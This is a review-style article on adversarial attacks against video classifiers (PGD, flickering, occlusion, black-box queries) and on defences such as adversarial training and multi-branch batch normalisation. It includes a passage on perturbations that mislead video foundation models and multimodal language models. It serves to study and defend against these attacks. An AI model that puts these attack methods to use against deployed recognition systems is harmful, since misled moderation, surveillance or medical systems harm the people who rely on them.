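# Defending Video Recognition Models Against Adversarial Attacks: Restoration, Adversarial Training and Temporal Consistency

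## Video classifiers, the attacks on them and how a defence is tested

Video recognition models, or video classifiers, are neural networks that label short clips, usually with the action someone performs in them. People use them in content moderation, surveillance, sports analysis and medicine. Like image classifiers, they misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the network give the wrong label. The alteration is usually slight. A person watching an adversarial video of a man juggling still sees juggling, but the classifier may assign nearly all its probability to another action.

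Researchers first described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013 and turned to video a few years later. They have published many more attacks on video models than defences. Some defences clean the video before it reaches the classifier, or clean the features inside the network. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked videos. Other methods rely on temporal consistency, the expected agreement between neighbouring frames, which attacks tend to disturb. Most defences appear effective in the paper that introduced them, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attack, the test videos and what the attacker knew.

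### From pixels to a label

A video classifier takes a clip as an array X of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour channels. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) write the classifier as a function F with parameters θ that maps X to K probabilities, one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

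Architectures differ mainly in how they handle time. Some older ones apply an image network to each frame separately and combine the results in a later layer. 3D convolutional networks use filters that span a few pixels and a few frames, so they can respond to movement as well as shape. C3D is an early example; I3D builds its 3D filters by "inflating" those of a trained image network. SlowFast has a slow pathway that takes in few frames and captures what the scene looks like, and a fast pathway that takes in many frames and captures motion. Side connections carry the fast pathway's results into the slow one. Video transformers cut the clip into small blocks of space and time, convert each block into a vector (a token), and use attention layers to relate tokens anywhere in the clip to one another. For example, a clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels gives 3,136 tokens if each block covers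 16 × 16 pixels and two frames.

With three colour channels, that clip holds 32 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 4,816,896 values, 32 times as many as one image of the same size, and an attacker may be free to change all of them. To a first approximation, an attacker who can change each value by up to ε can raise the classifier's loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so tiny effects add up across the clip. However, the gradient for each value may shrink as the number of frames grows, so a video is not necessarily 32 times easier to attack than an image. The extra values also make the attack harder for someone without access to gradients, who has to search almost five million dimensions for a useful direction by trial and error.

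### The attacker's problem

Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, state the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L\big(F(X+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)$$

X is the original video and y its correct label. The perturbation δ is an array of the same shape as X, which the attacker adds to the video. L is the loss, here cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier gives y less probability. The classifier's parameters θ stay fixed. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, and p sets how that size is measured. With p = ∞ (the ℓ∞ norm), ε caps the change to each value, so a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8. With p = 2 (the ℓ2 norm), ε caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker can change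 some pixels a lot and others only a little. The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label; in a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so attackers climb the loss step by step. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the ℓ∞ norm repeats the update

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big\{\delta_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),\, y)\big)\big\}$$

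for a fixed number of steps. Here i counts the steps, ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry of that gradient is positive or negative. Every value therefore moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then clips any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε. The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs, and keeps the whole perturbation within the ℓ2 limit. On video, the attacker computes the gradient for the entire clip at once.

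Researchers also test defences against several attacks related to PGD. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. I-FGSM takes many small steps and is nearly identical to PGD. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so earlier gradients influence the current step.

An attack's strength depends heavily on its step size and number of steps. Kinfu and Vidal attacked a 3D ResNeXt-101 network and found that the best step size grew linearly with the budget ε, at about 0.2(ε + 1) in pixel values, which gives 1 for a budget of 4 and 1.8 for a budget of 8. Much smaller steps made the attack very weak, and larger steps also weakened it. Using too few steps has the same effect. Five steps of 1/255 are just enough to use up a budget of 4/255, but with a budget of 8/255 they can change a pixel by at most 5/255. A tester who raises the budget without adjusting the step size or number of steps will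 overestimate the model's robustness.

### What the attacks change

Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020), in *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, ran six attacks of five gradient steps each on an undefended 3D ResNet-18, a small 3D convolutional network. The network correctly labels 76.90% of unaltered test videos from UCF-101, a dataset of human actions.

| Attack | What it changes | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack |
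|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD | Every value in the clip | 4/255 for each value | 2.56% |
| ℓ2 PGD | Every value, some more than others | ℓ2 norm of 160 | 3.25% |
| MultAV | Every value, by multiplication | A factor of 1.04 | 7.19% |
| Rectangular occlusion | A 30 × 30 rectangle in each frame | Any pixel value | 0.16% |
| Adversarial framing | A border 10 pixels wide | Any pixel value | 0.24% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 100 scattered pixels in each frame | Any pixel value | 4.39% |

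Most attacks add a perturbation to the video. *MultAV* (Lo and Patel, 2020) multiplies the pixel values instead, and bounds the ratio of the new value to the old. With a bound of 1.04, a bright pixel of value 200 can rise to 208, while a dark one of value 25 can rise only to 26, so the perturbation follows the outlines of objects in the scene. The attack is designed to have different statistics from additive noise because a defence may have learned to handle only additive noise.

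The last three attacks in the table change few pixels but can set them to any value, and the changes are visible to a viewer. Occlusion and framing imitate what a sticker or physical frame could do in front of a camera. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, adapted the occlusion attack from images. The image version searches for the most damaging place to put a rectangle. To save computation, they placed the rectangle at random in each frame and ran PGD inside it. Even this weaker version left the undefended network with almost no accuracy.

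Other attacks exploit time more directly. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues adds one colour offset to each whole frame. For a 32-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 96 numbers, three per frame. The clip flickers slightly, as if the lighting had changed, but no single frame contains a suspicious pattern. With a separate pattern for each video, the attack fooled I3D every time with offsets averaging about 1% of the pixel range. One pattern for all videos fooled it on 93% of them, but needed offsets of 15.5%. The team also reproduced the attack in a real room with an LED bulb.

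Frame saliency attacks rank the frames by their influence on the loss and perturb them one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the label changes.

Temporal translation (TT) is an attack for crafting a perturbation on one network and using it against another. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, observed that the relative importance of a clip's frames differs considerably between networks, so a perturbation fitted to one network's pattern transfers badly. Their attack shifts the clip backwards and forwards by up to L frames, giving 2L + 1 versions including the original. It computes a gradient for each version, shifts the gradients back into the original order and takes a weighted sum. The average success rate against networks the attacker could not access was 61.56% on the Kinetics-400 dataset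 and 48.60% on UCF-101.

*Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers* (Li, Aich and colleagues, 2021) presents Geo-Trap, an attack that needs no substitute network. It sends slightly different clips to the target and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. To shrink the search, it draws one frame of random noise and warps it for each frame of the clip by a random shift, rotation, scaling or skew. Each warp takes six numbers, so for a clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels the search covers 150,720 numbers instead of 4,816,896. In targeted attacks on the Jester dataset, Geo-Trap used about 73.55% fewer queries than the best earlier method.

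U3D (universal 3-dimensional perturbations) is also a black-box attack. Its perturbation extends over time as well as space and is meant to work on many videos. StyleFool uses style transfer to change how a clip looks. A limit on how much each pixel may change is not very informative for this kind of attack, because the colours can change a good deal while the clip still looks natural.

### What the attacker knows

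How much harm an attack does can depend on what the attacker has access to. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2025) distinguishes black-box, gray-box and adaptive attacks. A black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's parameters or gradients, and either crafts the video on a substitute network, as in TT, or queries the target, as in Geo-Trap. A gray-box attacker knows the classifier fully but not the defence in front of it. An adaptive attacker knows both. If P is the defence (for example, a network that cleans the video), the adaptive attacker treats F(P(X)) as a single model and runs PGD on it.

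Many papers use "white-box" without saying whether the attacker knows the defence as well as the classifier. This makes no difference for adversarial training, or any other defence that consists entirely of the network's own weights, because plain PGD against the trained network is already an adaptive attack. When the defence is a cleaning step in front of the classifier, the difference is large, and results reported as "white-box" are often gray-box.

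Adaptive attacks are hard to run when P has no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds its values, and backpropagating through a large generative model may need more memory than the attacker has. With backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with a simple function, often just P(X) ≈ X, when computing gradients. The approximation is crude, but the resulting gradient tends to point in roughly the right direction because a cleaned video closely resembles its input.

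Randomness is the other common obstacle. If the defence adds fresh noise on every run, a gradient from one run reflects that run's noise and may be useless on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients over many runs. With 20 runs per step, a 100-step PGD attack takes 2,000 passes through the defence and the classifier. This is a lot of computation on video, so testers are strongly tempted to use fewer runs or steps.

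### Signs of a weak test

A defence that makes gradients useless can look robust even though many adversarial videos still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Kinfu and Vidal note that several image defences had this problem, including one that replaced patches of the input with clean ones and one that randomly switched off parts of the network.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published for image classifiers in 2020, leaves the tester fewer choices. It runs several attacks in turn, including versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and a random search that is particularly useful against gradient masking because it uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

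A reader can check a published table for a failed adaptive attack without rerunning the experiments. An attacker with full knowledge of a defence should do at least as well as one who knows less, because they can always ignore part of what they know and run the gray-box or black-box attack instead. If a defence scores higher under the adaptive attack than under a less informed one, the adaptive attack has failed, and the lower score is the better estimate. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that black-box attacks are generally weaker than better-informed ones and often cannot fully assess a defence.

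The other check is that accuracy should not rise when the attack's budget grows. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the best attack at the larger budget is at least as strong. If accuracy does rise, the search for perturbations went wrong, perhaps because the step size suited only one of the two budgets. Results can pass both checks even if all the attacks were weak.

### Datasets, scores and sampling error

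Most tests use one or more of three collections of human action clips. UCF-101 has 13,320 videos in 101 classes, which Kinfu and Vidal split into 9,537 for training and 3,783 for testing. HMDB-51 has about 7,000 clips, many of them from films, in 51 classes. Kinetics-400 has about 275,000 videos in 400 classes, with some 220,000 for training, 18,000 for validation and 35,000 for testing.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered videos the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Some papers instead give the attack success rate, which is usually the share of correctly classified videos that the model misclassifies after the attack. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 75% has a robust accuracy of 20%, assuming the attack does not correct any mistakes.

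The choice of test videos can change what a robust accuracy score means. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests on 100 videos per dataset, all of which the victim model already classifies correctly, so clean accuracy is 100% by construction. A robust accuracy of 30% on such a set means that the attack caused the model to misclassify 70 of the 100 videos. For a classifier that starts at 77% on the full test set, the same score means that the attack caused new errors on 47 in every 100 videos.

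One hundred videos is also a small sample, but tests of this size are common because strong attacks on video are slow. At an observed robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. At an observed 10%, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. On the full UCF-101 test set, the interval at 50% extends only about 1.6 points either way.

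Chance affects comparisons between defences more. If two defences are tested on separate random samples of 100 videos and score around 50%, their scores have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both on the same videos helps, because only the videos on which their results differ affect the comparison. If their results differ on 20 of the 100 videos, a lead of about 9 points is enough. Papers seldom report that count, so a lead of three or four points on 100 videos is weak evidence that one defence is better.

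### How current models hold up

Newer architectures are still vulnerable to attack. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) reports that undefended classifiers averaged 5.2% accuracy under I-FGSM at 8/255.

Attackers can now also exploit the public foundation models on which many video systems are built. These are large networks trained on a broad collection of videos, which other teams then adapt to their own tasks. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that uses only the public model, with no knowledge of the final task or its data. The attack pushes the features of the altered clip away from those of the clean one and makes the features of neighbouring frames less consistent with each other. One target was AdaTAD, a fine-tuned version of the public model VideoMAE that finds when actions start and end in long videos. At 8/255, AdaTAD's mean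 average precision (out of 100) fell from 53.17 to 3.05, compared with 21.08 under plain I-FGSM on the same public model. Detectors that used VideoMAE without fine-tuning it fell below 1.

Lu and colleagues also flipped 48.8% of Gemini-2.0-flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT5-mini's on an action recognition task, using a different public model and a larger budget of 16/255. These figures are rough because they come from at most 100 videos.

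Results vary for systems that combine a video encoder with a language model. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) reports much milder effects from untargeted attacks. The largest drops among open-source models were 7.5 points for ShareGPT4Video-8B and 7.2 for mPLUG-Owl3-7B, and Video-ChatGPT-7B scored 4.5 points higher on the attacked videos than on the clean ones. Robustness is unlikely to explain that improvement, which suggests noise or an attack poorly suited to the model. The small drops in other models may partly have the same cause.

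Some attacks need no queries. FeatureFool takes a video the attacker chooses, finds the frame with the most motion, uses a public network to extract the pattern in that frame that most influences the decision, and adds this pattern to every frame of the victim's video. Tang and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 74% against C3D and I3D, while a competing attack needed roughly 3,000 to 5,000 queries per video for similar rates. But both models are old designs, and the perturbation is not especially small. The image quality they report corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 to 9.5 on the 0–255 scale, whereas an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can produce a root-mean-square change of at most 8.

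Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, use full access to the target model to design one printable texture that someone could stick on an object, rather than altering the pixels of a video file. The texture has to work in videos the attacker has never seen and from uncontrolled camera angles. When inserted digitally into held-out clips, it turned 34.7% of V-JEPA 2's correct action labels into errors, 25.7% of InternVideo2's and 17.7% of VideoMAE's. Covering part of an object can itself confuse a classifier, and a plain black patch of the same size caused 5.6%, 2.9% and 10.8% errors respectively. The texture's design therefore clearly causes most of the errors for V-JEPA 2 and InternVideo2. For VideoMAE, the difference is about 7 points on at most 144 clips, which is too small to be sure that the design matters.

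## Adversarial training on video: attack strength and several attack types

Adversarial training aims to make the classifier itself robust. During training, an attack alters each video, and the network learns to give the altered video its correct label. Whoever trains the network has to choose how strong the attack should be and whether to include more than one kind. The strongest attack does not always produce the most robust network, and a network that resists one kind of attack may fail almost completely against another.

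### The objective and one training step

Kinfu and Vidal write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(F(X+\delta;\theta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer part looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training data D. In practice PGD stands in for the exact maximum, and one training step runs as follows:

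1. Take a batch of videos and their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD on each video, which gives a perturbation aimed at the network in its current state.
3. Run the perturbed videos through the network and compute the loss against the correct labels.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the weights to lower that loss.

Adversarial training has to compute a new attack each time a video is reused, because the model's weights have changed since the last one. Many versions also include unaltered videos in the loss to limit the drop in clean accuracy. PGD is the usual attack, but others can be used. In *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024) trained on a sparse attack that perturbs a key frame of the clip.

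### What the attack costs

The attack takes up most of the computing time in adversarial training. An attack of T steps adds T forward and backward passes to every batch, so training takes T + 1 times as much computation as usual (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) refines this estimate. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because its backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well as the features. An attack step needs gradients only for the input, so it takes about as much as two. Ten attack steps plus the weight update therefore equal 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times the computation of an ordinary step. The paper's own figure is nine times, because its loss compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image, which requires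 extra passes.

On video, each of those passes covers a whole clip. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed 40 epochs (full runs through the training data) on UCF-101. Multi-step PGD training took 102 minutes for a 3D ResNet-18 and 372 minutes for Video Swin, a transformer. Their own method, which uses a single attack step and compensates with data augmentation, cut these times to 24 and 72 minutes.

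These training runs are small, with frames of only 112 × 112 pixels. Kinetics-400 has about 23 times as many training videos, and frames of 224 × 224 have four times as many pixels. If training time grew in proportion, multi-step training would take about 6.5 days for the 3D ResNet-18 and 24 days for Video Swin on the same hardware. This is probably why most experiments with adversarial training on video use UCF-101 or HMDB-51. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) questions whether every training example needs to be attacked, since some may contribute much less to robustness than others.

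### The strongest attack and the best training attack

Kinfu and Vidal wanted to know whether a stronger training attack gives a more robust network. They trained a 3D ResNeXt-101 on Kinetics-700, which has more than 650,000 videos, and fine-tuned it on UCF-101. They attacked it with many combinations of step size α and number of steps, and plotted the loss each combination reached.

For each budget ε from 1 to 12, the loss peaks in a narrow band of step sizes α around the proposed rule, α = 0.2(ε + 1). At budgets of 4 and 8, the rule gives step sizes of 1 and 1.8, so a pixel needs four or five steps to move from its original value to the edge of the budget. The loss is flat for α above 2ε, because a step that long takes a pixel to an edge of the budget from any starting point.

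After ten epochs of adversarial training at ε = 8, the peak was much lower and a wider range of step sizes came close to it. The best step size had not changed, so someone training at a fixed budget only needs to set it once.

Kinfu and Vidal then trained five networks with different budgets and step sizes. They tested them on UCF-101 with the loss-maximising step for each test budget, which gave these accuracies (%):

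| Training attack | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| ε = 8, α = 1.8 (maximises the loss) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| ε = 8, α = 0.9 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| ε = 8, α = 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| ε = 4, α = 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| ε = 12, α = 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |

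Training with the loss-maximising step lowered clean accuracy by 35 points and robust accuracy by 9 points at ε = 8, compared with a step equal to the budget. Adversarial training often reduces clean accuracy while improving robustness, but here both were lower, which suggests that the training itself went badly. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) addresses the same risk in image classifiers by stopping each attack early and letting the attacks run longer as training proceeds. Stopping early also saves computation.

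But the damage may depend on the budget or on other training settings. Kinfu and Vidal tried the loss-maximising step at only one training budget. Lo and Patel trained the same architecture on UCF-101 at ε = 4 with a step of 1, the value that the rule gives. Their network kept 78.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% under PGD at ε = 4, both higher than the accuracies of Kinfu and Vidal's network trained at ε = 4 with a step of 4. The smaller step clearly did not ruin training, but these figures do not show that it is better, because the two teams' test attacks and training recipes differ.

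### Whether a smaller training budget helps

Kinfu and Vidal also claim in their abstract that training with a smaller budget makes the network more robust at test time. This is true relative to the failed network. Against attacks at ε = 8, the network trained at ε = 4 scores 19.9%, and the failed network, trained at ε = 8 with the loss-maximising step, scores 13.9%. But the two networks also differ in how their step size relates to the budget.

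The three networks whose step equals their budget make a fairer comparison. At a test budget of 8, training at ε = 8 gives the highest accuracy, 23.3%, against 19.9% for ε = 4 and 17.8% for ε = 12. At a test budget of 4, training at ε = 4 is best, but only 0.6 points ahead of ε = 8. The smaller training budget is ahead at a test budget of 12, where ε = 8 scores 13.6% and ε = 12 scores 13.5%, a difference of about four videos. Later in the paper, Kinfu and Vidal say that a network trained at the attacker's budget almost always does best. The results better support a more modest claim, that raising the training budget can do harm. Raising it from 8 to 12 lowered clean accuracy by 30 points and also lowered robust accuracy at test budgets of 4 and 8.

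Evidence from images is mixed too. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 and attacked them all at 8. The network trained at 4 was the most robust, averaged over three runs. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), training slightly above the test budget, at 8.8/255 or 9.6/255, improved robustness marginally. The best budget probably depends on the rest of the training recipe. Very large budgets can also make training collapse. *SORA* (2026) compared four fast training methods at a budget of 16/255, and two ended with less than 9% accuracy under PGD, while the other two kept 27% and 29%.

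A defender seldom knows the attacker's budget in advance, so Kinfu and Vidal varied the budget during training in AAT and CAT.

### Training against several kinds of attack

A defender may not know the type of attack either. Lo and Patel trained 3D ResNeXt-101 networks against PGD at 4/255, against rectangular occlusion, or against both. They also tested the networks on adversarial framing and salt-and-pepper noise, which the combined training did not include. Every attack took five gradient steps. The last column below is the union accuracy, the share of test videos that a network labels correctly both unaltered and under each of the four attacks.

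| Training | Clean | PGD | Occlusion | Framing | Salt-and-pepper | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| PGD only | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion only | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Clean and both attacks, losses added | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| Clean and the worse attack for each video | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
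| Clean and both attacks, separate branches | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 40.7 |

Training on PGD alone gives almost no protection against occlusion or framing. Training on all the attacks together helps, but clean accuracy falls to about 70%, and the network is much less robust to each attack than one specialised for it.

Lo and Patel attribute this to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature x inside the network:

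$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The network keeps running averages of both to use after training, and it learns γ and β along with its other weights. If different kinds of video produce different feature values, the statistics of a mixed batch can be wrong for all of them. For example, if a feature averages 0 on clean videos and 4 on occluded ones, a batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 2.

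The remedy comes from image classification. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) treated clean and adversarial images as data from two domains and gave each its own batch normalisation. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) suggested adding another for each further type of data. *Towards Defending Multiple $\ell_p$-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) found that the running means and variances in batch normalisation also differ between types of attack.

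Lo and Patel give each batch-normalisation layer three branches, each with its own μ, σ, γ and β. One handles clean videos, one handles ℓp attacks such as PGD, and one handles attacks that someone could carry out physically, such as occlusion. The branches share all the network's other weights. Each training step generates PGD and occlusion attacks, each through its own branch. The clean, PGD and occluded videos then pass through their respective branches, and the optimiser updates the weights using the sum of the three losses. With two five-step attacks and three sets of videos, each step takes as much computation as about 29 forward passes, nearly ten times as much as a step of ordinary training.

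The separate branches raised union accuracy from 17.3% to 40.7% and came within about three percentage points of the specialised networks' robustness to PGD and occlusion. On a second architecture, 3D Wide ResNet-50, they reached a union accuracy of 39.5%, against 3.5% for the best method without branches.

The three-branch network did not consistently outperform training on a single attack when tested on unseen attacks. It scored 57.0% under framing, compared with 54.0% for training on occlusion alone, and 60.4% under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 67.1% for training on PGD alone. Most of the protection therefore comes from the resemblance between each unseen attack and one of the training attacks, and the branches let one network benefit from both resemblances. An attack that resembles neither PGD nor occlusion, such as flickering, would be a harder test.

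Mismatched statistics may also be only part of the explanation. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on clean and adversarial images together at a budget of 16/255. Fully separate branches gave 23.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Separating only the learned parameters, γ and β, gave 23.4%, while separating only the statistics, μ and σ, gave 10.6%, so the learned parameters mattered more. At 8/255 the two partial versions were nearly equal. The experiments also show that PGD alone can be misleading. At 8/255, a single-branch network scored 49.8% under ten-step PGD but 7.0% under AutoAttack.

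### Choosing the branch

Incoming videos are not labeled as clean or attacked, so the system must choose a branch for each one. In the first version of Lo and Patel's paper, a separate 3D ResNet-50 classifies each video as clean, PGD-like or occlusion-like, and a switch sends it to the matching branch. This detector wrongly flagged 16.5% of clean videos as attacked, but clean accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 83.1% because the PGD branch also handles clean videos fairly well. Against an attacker who targeted the matching branch and ignored the detector, the system scored 48.5% under PGD and 67.4% under occlusion.

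Lo and Patel then gave the attacker gradients through the detector and classifier together. Accuracy rose to 82.9% under PGD and 75.7% under occlusion. They take this as a sign that the combined system can be more robust, but a better-informed attacker should never do worse. The attack appears to have failed, because the occluding rectangles were still almost the plain grey they started as.

An attack that fooled the detector could do far more damage, because each branch resists mainly its own kind of attack. If the attacker could choose the branch for every video, accuracy would be 21.3% for PGD videos sent to the clean branch. It would be 7.7% for occlusion videos and 1.9% for framing videos sent to the PGD branch. The system's robustness therefore depends on how hard the detector is to fool, and the failed attack is no evidence of how hard that is.

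In the final version, Lo and Patel call the method MultiBN and replace the detector with a selection module trained together with the rest of the network. The module uses Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation of a hard choice, so gradients can flow through the selection and an attacker can target the whole system. Clean accuracy is 74.2%, about nine points lower than with the detector and only 1.4 points above the better of the two methods without branches. Lo and Patel also tried a black-box attack and concluded that gradient masking does not explain MultiBN's robustness. But they crafted that attack on an undefended network, and its PGD version lowered the accuracy of each of the five defences they compared by at most 1.3 points, so it was too weak to reveal much about gradient masking.

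Later work on images avoids the choice. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a network without batch normalisation. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, it reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 23.6% under PGD, compared with 59.3% and 13.6% for ordinary adversarial training. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) keeps separate branches during training but sends every image through the adversarial branch afterwards.

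### How strong the test attacks were

Kinfu and Vidal object that Lo and Patel tested their defence only on weak attacks. Lo and Patel's main results do come from five-step attacks, with PGD limited to 4/255, but they also report tests with larger budgets, rectangles and borders, and more altered pixels. The three-branch network's union accuracy fell from 40.7% to 27.1% and then, in the hardest set of tests, to 6.7%. Its accuracy under PGD fell much less, from 46.4% at 4/255 to 40.3% at 8/255 and 37.9% at 16/255.

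That slow decline is suspicious, because Kinfu and Vidal's network, trained at ε = 4, lost half its robust accuracy when the test budget rose from 4 to 8. Lo and Patel mention raising the budget but don't say whether they also changed the step size or the number of steps. If both stayed the same, five steps of 1/255 left most of the extra budget unused, so the PGD accuracies at 8/255 and 16/255 are probably too high.

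It is also unclear how badly PGD training alone fails against patches and borders. Wang, Liu and colleagues' PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18 kept 35.4% accuracy under occlusion and 24.4% under framing, while Lo and Patel's network kept 5.0% and 0.6%. Part of the occlusion gap comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues' weaker attack, since even their undefended network kept 15.3%. Attack strength does not explain the framing gap, because framing left the undefended networks in both studies below 2%. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained at 8/255 rather than 4/255 and used a smaller network, and either difference could matter. A shared benchmark could help settle the question, but all ten defences in the one Plinskiy and colleagues released in 2026 process the input, and none of its 30 classifiers is adversarially trained.

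## Changing the attack during training: adaptive and curriculum schedules

Kinfu and Vidal proposed two ways to train one network against a range of attack budgets. Adaptive adversarial training (AAT) draws the budget at random, with probabilities that depend on the network's current losses. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) goes through the budgets in increasing order. On UCF-101, CAT did better than AAT, but it performed badly when the order was reversed.

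Kinfu and Vidal present AAT and CAT as separate methods, but later papers blur the distinction. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, describe AAT as combining curriculum-style and adaptive training, so a row labelled "AAT" in a later comparison may not refer to Kinfu and Vidal's algorithm.

### How AAT chooses a budget

AAT needs a list of budgets and a step size for each. Kinfu and Vidal used budgets of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 pixel values, and set the step size equal to the budget because the loss-maximising step had trained so badly. The algorithm starts with random probabilities for the seven budgets, then works as follows:

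1. Draw a budget ε for the next batch of videos, using the current probabilities.
2. Look up the step size α for that budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on the batch with this ε and α.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked batch.
5. After every tenth epoch, attack the training videos at each budget in turn, and reset each budget's probability to its share of the total loss.

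In symbols, the last step sets

$$P(\epsilon_i) = \frac{\sum_{n} L\big(F(X_n+\delta_n^{i};\theta),\,y_n\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{n} L\big(F(X_n+\delta_n^{j};\theta),\,y_n\big)}$$

where δ with indices n and i is the attack on video n at budget i. Suppose the list holds only the budgets 4, 8 and 12, and the network's mean losses under them are 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. The losses add up to 4.8, so the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

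The interval between updates is ten epochs or the total number of epochs divided by the number of budgets, whichever is smaller, so short training runs update more often. With seven budgets, a 35-epoch run would update every five epochs. As written, each update attacks the whole training set at each of the six nonzero budgets, which takes more than half as much computation as the ten epochs of training before it.

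The rule gives the largest budget the highest probability at every update, because a competent attack reaches at least as high a loss at 12 as at 4. In the example, the average budget drawn is 9.3, compared with 8 under equal probabilities. If the network becomes almost as good at 12 as at 4 during training, the probabilities move towards equality, but small budgets never become more likely than large ones. Unaltered videos, at budget 0, always get the lowest probability, which probably lowers AAT's clean accuracy somewhat.

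### CAT and the image curriculum

CAT follows a fixed schedule instead of estimating probabilities. Kinfu and Vidal raised the budget from 0 to 12 at set intervals, again with the step size equal to the budget, so the network started on unaltered videos and finished on the strongest attacks. For comparison, they also ran the schedule in reverse.

The name comes from an earlier method for image classifiers. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) raised the number of PGD steps during training and kept the budget fixed, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. An attack of k steps used a step size of ε/k, so even a one-step attack could use the whole budget, and adding steps only made the search within it more thorough. Training began on clean images and ended with seven steps on CIFAR-10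 and ten on SVHN. The number of steps rose only when accuracy on a validation set had not improved for ten epochs, whereas the video method follows a fixed schedule.

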